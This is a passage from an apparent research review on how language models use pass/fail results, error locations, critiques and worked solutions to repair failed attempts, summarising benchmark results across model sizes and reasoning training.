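These results apply to learners that identify good steps by comparing outcomes. A model that can recognise bad arithmetic doesn't need that comparison, so the limits do not apply directly to reflection. They do show how much information the model's existing knowledge has to supply instead.

### What richer feedback adds

In the ten-step example, telling the models which step is wrong gives the first model 3.3 bits of information and the second 1.8, because the second already had some information about which step it was. Feedback that identifies the error should therefore help weak models most.

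In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculate how much different kinds of feedback can help a learner find a hidden solution with L steps and |S| possibilities for each step. They measure difficulty roughly as the length of the longest series of attempts in which earlier feedback never determines whether the next attempt will succeed. The table places their results in a wider ranking of feedback, from least to most informative.

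| Feedback | What the model still has to work out | Upper bound on difficulty | With 10 steps and 10 possibilities each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Where the error is, why it is wrong and what to do instead | \|S\|^L | 10 billion |
| Error output | Which step caused the symptom, and what to do instead | None given | None given |
| Location of the first error | What to do instead | \|S\| × L | 100 |
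| Explanation that includes the correction | How to carry out the correction and finish the task | L | 10 |
| Worked solution | How to use it | Constant | About 1 |

The figures in the last column leave out constant factors and assume a learner that interprets feedback perfectly but can't tell which steps are plausible. Language models can misinterpret an explanation, but they can also rule out most of the 10 billion candidates as implausible, which is why they can learn from a pass or fail result alone.

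The closest experimental test of the ranking is *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Five models each tried to repair the same 572 faulty Python functions, with one attempt per function and different kinds of feedback. The least informative feedback was a fixed message that the code was wrong, which amounts to pass or fail feedback. Since every model worked on the same bugs, a stronger model could not do better merely because its own errors were easier to fix. The table shows the percentage of functions repaired, averaged over the benchmark's three sources of tasks, for the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, and the weakest by a small margin, GLM-4.

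| Feedback | Average of five models | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The code is wrong" | 53.1 | 60.2 | 46.4 | 13.8 |
| Warnings from code-checking tools | 49.2 | 56.0 | 45.8 | 10.2 |
| Test results | 57.9 | 66.9 | 52.3 | 14.6 |
| Explanation written without the solution | 48.8 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 14.8 |
| Explanation written with the solution | 62.9 | 68.7 | 58.9 | 9.8 |

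An explanation from a writer who had seen the correct code narrowed the gap between the two models from 13.8 points to 9.8, as the ten-step example would suggest. Test results did not narrow it, possibly because the model still has to work out why a test failed, whereas a good explanation includes the reason.

The evidence is weak, though. Each repair rate has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the gap could have narrowed by chance. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from 178 real bugs in GitHub projects, where the gap fell from about 22 points to 12. The models also saw a description of what each function should do, so they may have written some repairs from scratch without using the feedback.

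Longer feedback did not always lead to more repairs. Warnings from code-checking tools led to fewer than the bare message, probably because many had nothing to do with the bug. Explanations written without the solution did worst, and all five models repaired fewer functions with them than with the bare message. A self-reflection is also an explanation written without the solution. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations in this experiment, and it was probably weaker than most of the models that received them, so the result does not mean that self-reflection is generally harmful.

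Song and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback during training. Llama 3.1 8B attempted a problem, received either a written critique or one sentence stating whether its answer was correct, and tried again. Critiques generally produced better results on logic puzzles and competition maths. But with one standard training method, they barely improved first attempts on the puzzles, so the model did not always learn from richer feedback. A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, so part of their value probably came from the larger model's knowledge.

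*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* compared error output with worked solutions. Before any training, Qwen3-8B solved 32.5% of programming problems when its prompt included the error output from a failed attempt. It solved 42.4% when the prompt instead included a correct solution from another of its attempts, if there was one. Including both gave almost no further gain.

However, a worked solution doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of a failure. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first mistake in a student's solution even when given the correct solution, partly because the student may have taken a different route. A corrected version of the student's work made the mistake easier to find. A full solution is the most useful feedback for passing the same task again, but the location of the error may be more useful for learning what went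 wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), models that were poor at finding mistakes did better on five reasoning tasks once the researchers told them where the mistake was.

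## Finding the cause of a failure

Strong and weak models could first differ in how well they diagnose a failure. Their final scores can't be used to measure this difference, because a stronger model is usually also better at carrying out a fix. To isolate diagnosis, researchers have to vary the source of the explanation while the same model attempts the repair.

### Swapping the model that explains the failure

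Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) did this for programming in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* by splitting the process into four stages. First, a model writes a program. The computer then runs it on the task's unit tests and, if it fails, returns a message with either the error that stopped the program or an input for which the output was wrong. A feedback model reads the task, the program and the message, and briefly explains what went wrong. Finally, the model that wrote the program uses all this to write a new one.

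Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They used tasks from HumanEval and 300 tasks from APPS, a set of programming challenges ranging from introductory to competition level.

They gave Code Llama explanations from GPT-3.5 on both benchmarks and from GPT-4 on HumanEval, and gave GPT-3.5 explanations from GPT-4 on APPS. In every pairing, the weaker model solved more tasks with the stronger model's explanations than with its own, whatever the number of attempts. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained more from GPT-4's explanations than from GPT-3.5's. On APPS, neither weaker model had clearly beaten an equal number of fresh attempts by explaining its own failures, but both did with a stronger model's explanations.

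So Code Llama and GPT-3.5 could write repairs that they did not find on their own, which is good evidence that their own explanations limited them. But a stronger model's explanation may also contain part of the solution, such as the name of the right algorithm, so the swap tests the whole explanation and not only the search for the cause. Olausson and colleagues also did not try the reverse swap, in which a strong model works from a weak model's explanations.

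They then tested whether GPT-4's own diagnoses were limiting its repairs. Sixteen programmers explained the errors in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, two programmers per program. GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each human explanation, and 25 from each of two explanations of its own.

| Difficulty | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed with human explanations |
|---|---|---|
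| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

People's explanations helped proportionally more on harder problems, although, judging from the percentages, only six of the 40 programs came from each of the two harder levels. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the programmers' explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a fix.

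The explainer always had an error message, so these results concern feedback richer than pass or fail. Even with the message, GPT-4 misdiagnosed two in five failures. Diagnosis is presumably harder from a pass or fail result alone, but the experiment doesn't measure how much harder, or whether the gap between strong and weak models would widen.

### Telling a model where it went wrong

An explanation usually gives both the location of the mistake and a way to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding the mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn had written for five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking objects as they change places, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. Most of the solutions contain a mistake,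 and a label marks the step with the first one.

The mistakes are easy to spot. In one example, a model sorting four words drops "hypochlorite" from its list at the fourth step. People without special expertise labelled the mistakes in four of the five tasks and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

The models had to name the first faulty step or say that there was none. When they judged each step with a yes or no, GPT-4 was right 52.9% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 48.3%, PaLM 2 Unicorn 23.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 14.8%. These scores depend heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about each step, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on tracking objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction.

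To test correction, Tyen and colleagues used the labels to restart PaLM 2 Unicorn at the mistake. A program kept the earlier steps, sampled a different version of the faulty step, and let the model finish. For comparison, they restarted the model at randomly chosen steps. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Task | Restart at the mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
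| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

The correct location multiplied the repair rate by 1.7 to 3.5. Most of the wrong answers still stayed wrong, so the model lacked more than the location. The model also didn't have to understand its mistake, since the program did the rewinding. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities the model needed to write a solution in the first place.

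Finding mistakes may not require a large model. Tyen and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, on labelled mistakes from four tasks and tested it on a fifth, leaving out each of the five tasks in turn. Otter beat Unicorn on four of the five, and on closing brackets it scored 34% to Unicorn's 11%. But those Unicorn scores come from the simplest prompt. When Unicorn reasoned about each step, it did better than Otter on tracking objects.

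### Critiques and model scale

If diagnosis limits repair, larger models will overcome that limit only if they get better at diagnosis faster than their mistakes get harder to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured both trends in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained five OpenAI models of different capability to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries.

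People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in fewer than 70% of the best models'. Even so, the larger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries. This was also true among only the summaries in which people had found a flaw. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their summaries, while small ones gained little or nothing.

A "larger" model here is one with a lower prediction error after training, because the five models differed in more than size. On artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetising, the trend was less consistent, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

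They also compared how well a model can tell that an answer is flawed with how well it can name the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap closes as models get larger. A larger model given pass or fail feedback could therefore be better at both and still be worse at naming flaws than at detecting them. This evidence is indirect because the models were specially trained to critique answers and weren't told whether the answers had passed or failed.

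### Size or reasoning training

Newer benchmarks test whether a model can name the step with the earliest mistake. Later steps may follow correctly from a wrong number, so fixing them would not help. The earliest mistake can be hard to find because a plausible step may look suspicious only once its consequences appear, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 expert-labelled solutions to maths problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by three of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5, to recent competition problems. Labelling these 200 solutions took more than 500 hours.

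Both groups score models with

F = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b is the accuracy on correct ones. A model that calls every solution correct scores zero. The table separates ordinary models from reasoning models, which have extra training in working through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
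| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 49.3 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 71.5 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | Not tested | 34.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | Not tested | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | Not tested | 26.8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Yes | Not tested | 45.3 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Yes | Not tested | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Not tested | 21.3 |
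| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 69.7 |

Larger models clearly do better on the easier benchmark. Qwen2.5's score nearly doubles between 7 and 72 billion parameters, although the 32B model does slightly worse than the 14B one. Reasoning training also seems to help, since QwQ beats a Qwen2.5 model more than twice its size.

On the harder benchmark, a tenfold increase in size does not improve Qwen2.5's score, while Qwen3 8B scores about twice as high as any of the Qwen2.5 models. Size has a mixed effect among the reasoning models. Qwen3 32B does worse than Qwen3 8B, but gpt-oss 120B does much better than gpt-oss 20B. Much of that last gap depends on what the models are asked to do. When Pandit and colleagues had the two gpt-oss models mark every step, and took the first step marked wrong as the answer, the models scored 64.8 and 57.8.

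Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in more than its reasoning training, so these comparisons can't isolate the cause. A cleaner test is to keep the model the same and vary how long it thinks. On the related task of judging whether each step is correct, gpt-oss 20B scored 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting and 70.9 at its highest, while gpt-oss 120B scored 61.5 and 74.6. The 20B model at its highest setting beat the 120B model at its lowest. A majority vote over many brief checks by the 20B model barely helped.

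These scores also reward a model for recognising correct solutions, which is unnecessary in reflection when a pass or fail result already identifies them. Pandit and colleagues also report the ordinary average of the two accuracies, M = (a + b)/2, so we can calculate each accuracy using ab = F × M. For GPT-4.1, the accuracies are 12% and 93%. The 12% is almost certainly for flawed solutions, since weaker models tended to call everything correct. GPT-5 found the first mistake in at least 63% of flawed solutions, while the three Qwen2.5 models found it in about 10%, whatever their size.

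The stronger model therefore still does better when only failures are counted. But the weak models' most common error was to report no mistake, an answer that a verdict of "incorrect" would rule out. Some of the gap on these benchmarks may come from weak models being worse at noticing a failure rather than at finding its cause. Pass or fail feedback would remove that part of the gap.

Scores for finding other models' mistakes may also overstate how well a model diagnoses its own. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily, and it was the weakest of the three at solving the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of mistakes in its own solutions.

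### Diagnosis after a verdict of failure

Samanta and colleagues used a setup closer to pass or fail feedback. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on maths, science and commonsense questions, and selected the failed attempts by checking each answer against the known one. The model then reread its steps and named the first wrong one, and a program restarted it from just before that step. However, the prompt printed in the paper still allowed the model to answer that every step was correct.

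When the models wrote their solutions as separate steps, 60% to 80% of the restarts began from a point with no earlier mistake. With ordinary, continuous reasoning, only 30% to 45% did. Larger models more often identified the exact step where the first mistake occurred, while smaller ones tended to miss it and blame a later one. Format and size therefore both matter, and training may too, since the largest model tested, gpt-oss 120B, is a reasoning model.

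In one example, a model mistakes a symptom of its error for the cause. The task is to find how fast unstable particles must travel for two thirds of them to reach a detector. The model sets up the problem wrongly at step 6 and reaches a wrong answer at step 10. It identifies step 10 as the mistake, restarts from step 9, and gets the same wrong answer. After this second failure, it traces the mistake back to step 6, and the next attempt succeeds.

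Restarts from a point free of mistakes were two to four times as likely to succeed as the others. Some of that difference may arise because mistakes that are easy to find are also easy to fix. The reference locations are also uncertain, because they come from three other language models, which all picked the same step only 51% of the time.

A second paper from the same group gives better evidence that a model's own diagnosis contains useful information. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained models on new continuations of the models' own failed attempts. Training worked better when the model chose the restart point by locating its mistake than when the restart point was random.

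They also calculate how much perfect diagnosis would help an idealised learner. If a fraction p of the points it visits offers a worthwhile improvement, knowing which ones cuts the samples it needs by a factor of 1/p². At p = 10%, it would need a hundredth as many samples. Real models locate their mistakes imperfectly, so they would save less.

### Current models and longer attempts

Newer models are much better at finding mistakes in reasoning. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located mistakes in failed solutions and proposed a replacement for each faulty step. It had the problem and the failed reasoning but no reference answer, which is roughly what a model has when it reflects on a pass or fail result. GPT-6.1 Sol checked 48 of the locations, confirmed 42 as real errors, and judged the replacement correct for 33 of those 42.

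So about 69% of the sample had both a real error and a valid fix. This check does not show that each error was the first one or that it caused the wrong answer, and two models from the same developer may share blind spots. Still, GPT-6 Astra's result is much better than GPT-4's in 2023, when GPT-4 often missed obvious slips.

Stronger models can also find faults that aren't there. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, while a model with 35 billion parameters accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected 17 valid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections happened because it was too strict. After a real failure, the same strictness could lead a model to mistake a harmless gap for the cause.

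Researchers also measure how well models diagnose failures in agents' longer attempts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as naming the earliest step whose error made the system fail. Every transcript is a known failure, so a model can't score well just by detecting that something went wrong.

*FALAT* (2026) reports near-zero accuracy for small models on this task and unstable results for medium and large ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model working alone, identified the right step in 38.8% of failures by automatically generated agent systems and 18.9% of failures by hand-built ones. A procedure that traced the dependencies between steps raised the best results to 46.0% and 29.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so the best models can probably do better now.

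Such percentages also need a baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), the first error came at step one in 68.1% of 116 flawed research attempts. A program that always picked step one would score 68.1% without reading the attempts, whereas random guessing would score about 7%.

Training can make up for a lot of size here too. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), AgenTracer is Qwen3 8B trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failures with the faulty step labelled. Based on the margins reported in *FALAT*, AgenTracer scores about 37% on the automatically generated systems, close to Claude Sonnet 4, and about 24% on the hand-built ones, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.

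## Acting on feedback

Even a correct diagnosis helps only if the model can use it to produce a better attempt. Researchers can test this ability separately by supplying good feedback, which leaves the model little to diagnose. One early experiment seemed to show that only very large models could use such feedback.

### Removing a word from a sentence

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, asked GPT-3 models to remove specific insults from sentences. Each sentence contained one to ten insults, and the model had to remove up to three. The prompt named the words to remove, so the model did not have to diagnose the problem itself. In the paper's example, the sentence is "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot", and the instruction is to remove "jerk" and leave the rest unchanged.

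The table shows how often the models' answers exactly matched the target sentence. The scores come from a follow-up paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), and some of the model sizes are third-party estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary GPT-3 | Version trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 1.2% | 1.6% |
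| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the 175-billion-parameter models used the feedback to a non-negligible extent. Training to follow instructions made little difference.

Exact matching may make the jump look sharper than it was, because one wrong word or comma turns a nearly perfect answer into a failure. The target in the printed example, "such a nice person and an idiot", drops a comma that the prompt never mentioned. A model that removed the insult neatly but kept that comma would have failed.

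If a model gets each word right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it matches a target of n words with probability pⁿ. The recipe for the sentences implies targets of about 16 words on average. At that length, the scores for ordinary GPT-3 correspond to per-word accuracies of roughly 76%, 78%, 86% and 94%. The step from Curie to Davinci is about the same size as the step from Babbage to Curie, despite a much larger increase in parameters. Real errors are not independent, so this calculation shows only that the table doesn't rule out gradual growth in the ability.

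Much smaller models can now do this kind of edit. Deleting a named word is one of the tasks in *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), a benchmark on which models with 7 to 132 billion parameters were much better at editing words than letters. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports overall scores above 99% on this benchmark for models that read text as bytes, or roughly one letter at a time. These models have 200 million to 3 billion parameters, and the smallest is about a thousandth the size of Davinci. Models of the same sizes that read text in larger chunks, as most language models do, scored 70% to 81%, so the form of the input mattered more than size here. The overall scores cover other tasks besides deleting words, but a model that scores above 99% can't have failed often on any one of them. Following an explicit correction therefore probably does not require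 a very large model.

### Good feedback that doesn't lead to a correct answer

On harder tasks, strong models can also fail to use good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered maths, trivia, science and general-knowledge exams, and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16.

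Whenever a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a program masked the final answer in its feedback. The model being tested then tried again, with its earlier attempts and all the feedback in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target accuracy, the score a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Scores usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% below it on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got above 20% in base 16.

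Another model, o4-mini, then classified the remaining errors. It labelled an error as resistance if the feedback was sound but the model that made the error had failed to incorporate it.

| Task | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

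Poor feedback accounted for most of the rest. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels. The AIME figures cover only a few errors, though, because the competition has 30 problems.

Stubbornness is sometimes a fair description of this "resistance". *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash solves a differential equation incorrectly. When a teacher model with access to the solution points out the faulty assumption, Gemini writes that it should stick with its answer and repeats it. After a more precise correction, it gives the same answer again without any visible reasoning.

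But the label also covers models that lack the knowledge or skill to make the correction. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, Llama 4 Scout has to name the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and chooses wheat. The feedback is an instruction to find the crop that came first, with no fact that would identify it. Scout chooses wheat again. It could have tried another option, but if it lacked the historical knowledge, the feedback was little help in choosing which one.

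Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations for resistance, and none held up:

- **Confidence.** The probability that a model gave its first answer did not predict how much it would improve.
- **Familiarity.** Llama 3.3's results showed no consistent relationship with the popularity of a question's subject, measured by Wikipedia page views.
- **Complexity.** Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although its first attempts were worse.
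- **The questions themselves.** The three Llama models mostly got stuck on different problems. Of the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one of them failed to solve, only one defeated all three.

Llama 3.3 was more accurate after feedback on questions that it had more often answered correctly across 100 independent attempts. This suggests that feedback works best when the model is already close to being able to solve the problem.

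Part of the problem was also that the model repeated answers it had already tried. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 answers per round and discarded the repeats, scores rose but still fell short of the target. Simply making the answers more random helped very little.

All five models were large, so the study can't show whether smaller models resist feedback more. Klissarov and colleagues found that larger Gemini 2.5 models tended to solve more problems over several rounds of feedback. But a model's first score did not determine how much it would improve. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started almost level on a set of advanced maths problems, but GPT-5 gained more. Training also helped, as Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly caught up with Pro after practising using a teacher's feedback.

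### A small model with the larger gain

One recent result seems to contradict the claim that stronger models benefit more. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, with a small one, Qwen3-8B. They planted four kinds of error, such as a reversed condition or a missing step, in responses to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, maths and logic. Each model revised the flawed responses once with no feedback and once with a short, casual message explaining how to fix the error. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

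They also collected 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations, in which users corrected the model, repeated a request or asked whether an answer was right.

| Data | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Points gained | Share of remaining failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 | 61% |
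| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |

The last column divides the points gained by the percentage of errors that remain without feedback. For the large model on planted errors, this is 9.3 / (100 − 86.3), or 68%. The small model gains more points on both kinds of data, but the large model fixes a larger share of the errors that remained.

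The points gained are useful for deciding whether to pass users' complaints on to a model, because they show how many more responses out of 100 would be fixed. The share of remaining failures that get fixed, like a repair rate, is a better guide to the model's ability, because it estimates how often feedback lets the model fix an error it would otherwise have left.

On planted errors, the large model's lead by this measure is too small to mean much, since it is about as large as the margin of error. A detailed breakdown in the paper also gives slightly different figures for the small model (49.2% and 80.8%), which would raise its share to 62%.

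The large model's lead is much wider on real conversations, and a direct count supports this. Feedback fixed 215 of the roughly 300 cases that the large model had failed without it (72%), and 274 of the small model's roughly 740 (37%). But the scoring is also least reliable on these conversations. A person who checked the judge's verdicts agreed with them well on planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real conversations (0.24).

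The two models also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. In a smaller test on planted errors, feedback raised gpt-oss 20B's success rate only from 48.5% to 54.7%, cutting its failures by 12%. It has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and started from a similar level, but benefited far less.

### Explicit and vague feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also gave the models less helpful messages about the planted errors. Some named the problem without giving the fix, and others said only that the response was wrong. The table uses the detailed figures for the small model.

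| Feedback | Large model, fixed | Small model, fixed | Large model, share of remaining failures | Small model, share of remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% | | |
| Says only that the response is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% | 47% | 33% |
| Gives the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% | 68% | 62% |

The gap between the two models is largest when they get no feedback and must find the error themselves, and most of it disappears when they are given the fix. Measured by share of remaining failures, the large model's lead is clearest when the feedback identifies the problem but not the solution.

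The results for "wrong" alone are too noisy to rank the models. They come from only 400 responses per model, and the large model's share is about 17% instead of 25% in an appendix that uses a different baseline for it.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) tested 13 open models, giving each up to ten attempts per problem. In one condition, a model that failed was told only to revise and correct its solution, which is close to pass or fail feedback. In another, a teacher model explained the most important mistake without giving the answer. The table shows repair rates calculated from the paper's results for the smallest and largest model in each family, using whichever teacher worked best for that model.

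| Model | Maths, told to revise | Maths, best teacher | Programming, told to revise | Programming, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 25% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 46% | 9% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 17% | 37% | 12% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 56% | 68% | 58% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 30% | 52% | 19% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41% | 53% | 63% | 83% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 34% | 44% | 29% | 63% |
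| gpt-oss 120B | 31% | 33% | 29% | 57% |

A good teacher helped every model, and it usually helped the smaller ones proportionally more. When told only to revise, Qwen3.5 27B repaired more than three times as many of its maths failures as the 2B model, but with a teacher it repaired less than twice as many. The maths gap between the Gemma 4 models almost disappeared with a teacher. The smaller gpt-oss model did about as well as the larger one without a teacher, and better with one.

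The Llama models are a partial exception. The ratio between their scores shrank too, but the gap in percentage points more than doubled, because neither model could do much without help. Below some level of skill, a model may gain little even from good feedback. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B solved no planning puzzles under any kind of feedback, while GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% when given suggestions about what to do.

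So strength seems to matter more for acting on vague feedback than on explicit instructions, as long as the model has the basic skills the task requires. The evidence that model size matters is weaker, since gpt-oss 120B repaired a smaller share of its failures than several much smaller models did.

In self-reflection, the model has to write the feedback as well as act on it. Cupiał and colleagues tested something close to this by having each model act as its own teacher. Compared with being told to revise, this raised Qwen3.5 27B's final maths score from 61.7% to 72.5% and Gemma 4 31B's from 66.0% to 71.5%. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 24.6% to 20.7%, but it reached 51.8% with its best teacher, so it could use good feedback even though its own didn't help. Gpt-oss 120B's score also fell with its own feedback, from 67.8% to 61.5%, so being large and starting with a high score did not guarantee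 a benefit.

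## Do models use the reward itself?

If stronger models gain more because they make better use of pass or fail results, their performance should drop when those results are false. Researchers can test this by keeping a model's past attempts in its prompt and changing only the rewards shown with them.

The method suits in-context reinforcement learning, where the prompt includes the rewards alongside the raw attempts. Reflexion is harder to test this way because the pass or fail result affects the next attempt mainly through the model's own reflection.

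### How the test works

Suppose a model has written two programs for the same task. One passes 90% of the unit tests and the other 10%, and the prompt for the next attempt contains both programs and their scores. To flip the rewards, an experimenter replaces each reward r with

r′ = r_max + r_min − r

Here the rewards run from 0 to 1, so the good program now appears with a score of 10% and the bad one with 90%. A model that relies on the scores will build on the bad program and should do worse than if it had seen neither. Random scores should be no more useful than none. If the model improves equally under every condition, the improvement comes from the attempts, not the rewards.

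However, a model that performs just as well when rewards are flipped may still be able to interpret rewards. It may recognise which program is better and ignore a false score. The test is therefore most informative on tasks where the model cannot otherwise tell good attempts from bad ones.

### Learning to label new messages

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) ran the test on classification in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. In Banking77, for example, the model reads a customer's message to a bank and has to name its category, which is one of 77 that the prompt does not list. The model then reads a sentence stating whether its answer was right. It never retries a message it got wrong, so it can improve only by applying what it has learned to new messages.

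Monea and colleagues' most stable method kept only the successes and gave each one a 10% chance of appearing in the next prompt. This varies the prompt and therefore the answers the model tries. The table shows accuracy on held-out messages for seven sizes of Qwen2.5, before and after learning. CLINC150 is a similar task with 150 categories.

| Parameters | Banking77, before | Banking77, after | Share of initial errors removed | CLINC150, before | CLINC150, after |
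|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.6% | 36.4% | 26% | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 9.2% | 52.4% | 48% | 18.2% | 68.4% |
| 3 billion | 9.4% | 61.4% | 57% | 14.8% | 81.2% |
| 7 billion | 6.2% | 72.2% | 70% | 15.4% | 83.8% |
| 14 billion | 14.4% | 73.0% | 68% | 24.8% | 88.2% |
| 32 billion | 14.4% | 77.8% | 74% | 28.0% | 88.4% |
| 72 billion | 21.2% | 79.4% | 74% | 36.0% | 90.6% |

Every size improved, but the smaller models levelled off at lower accuracies. Most of the advantage of size appears below 7 billion parameters. The series is good evidence that larger models learn more from correct examples they have found themselves. However, it doesn't test learning from failures, which is where self-reflection starts.

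Monea and colleagues altered the rewards for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the model's final accuracy when each prompt included a random tenth of its past attempts.

| Past attempts in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Successes only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Successes and failures, true rewards | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Successes and failures, no rewards | 30.8% | 38.8% |
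| Successes and failures, inverted rewards | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Failures only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

With both successes and failures in the prompt, true rewards beat missing or inverted ones by 13 to 19 points, so the model was using them. Part of the gain in the table remains without true rewards, probably because past messages and answers show which categories exist. Monea and colleagues write that removing or inverting the rewards left negligible gains, which is accurate for a simpler version of the method that filled the prompt with as many past attempts as would fit. In that version, accuracy on Banking77 ended at 3% without rewards and 10% with inverted ones, both below where it started.

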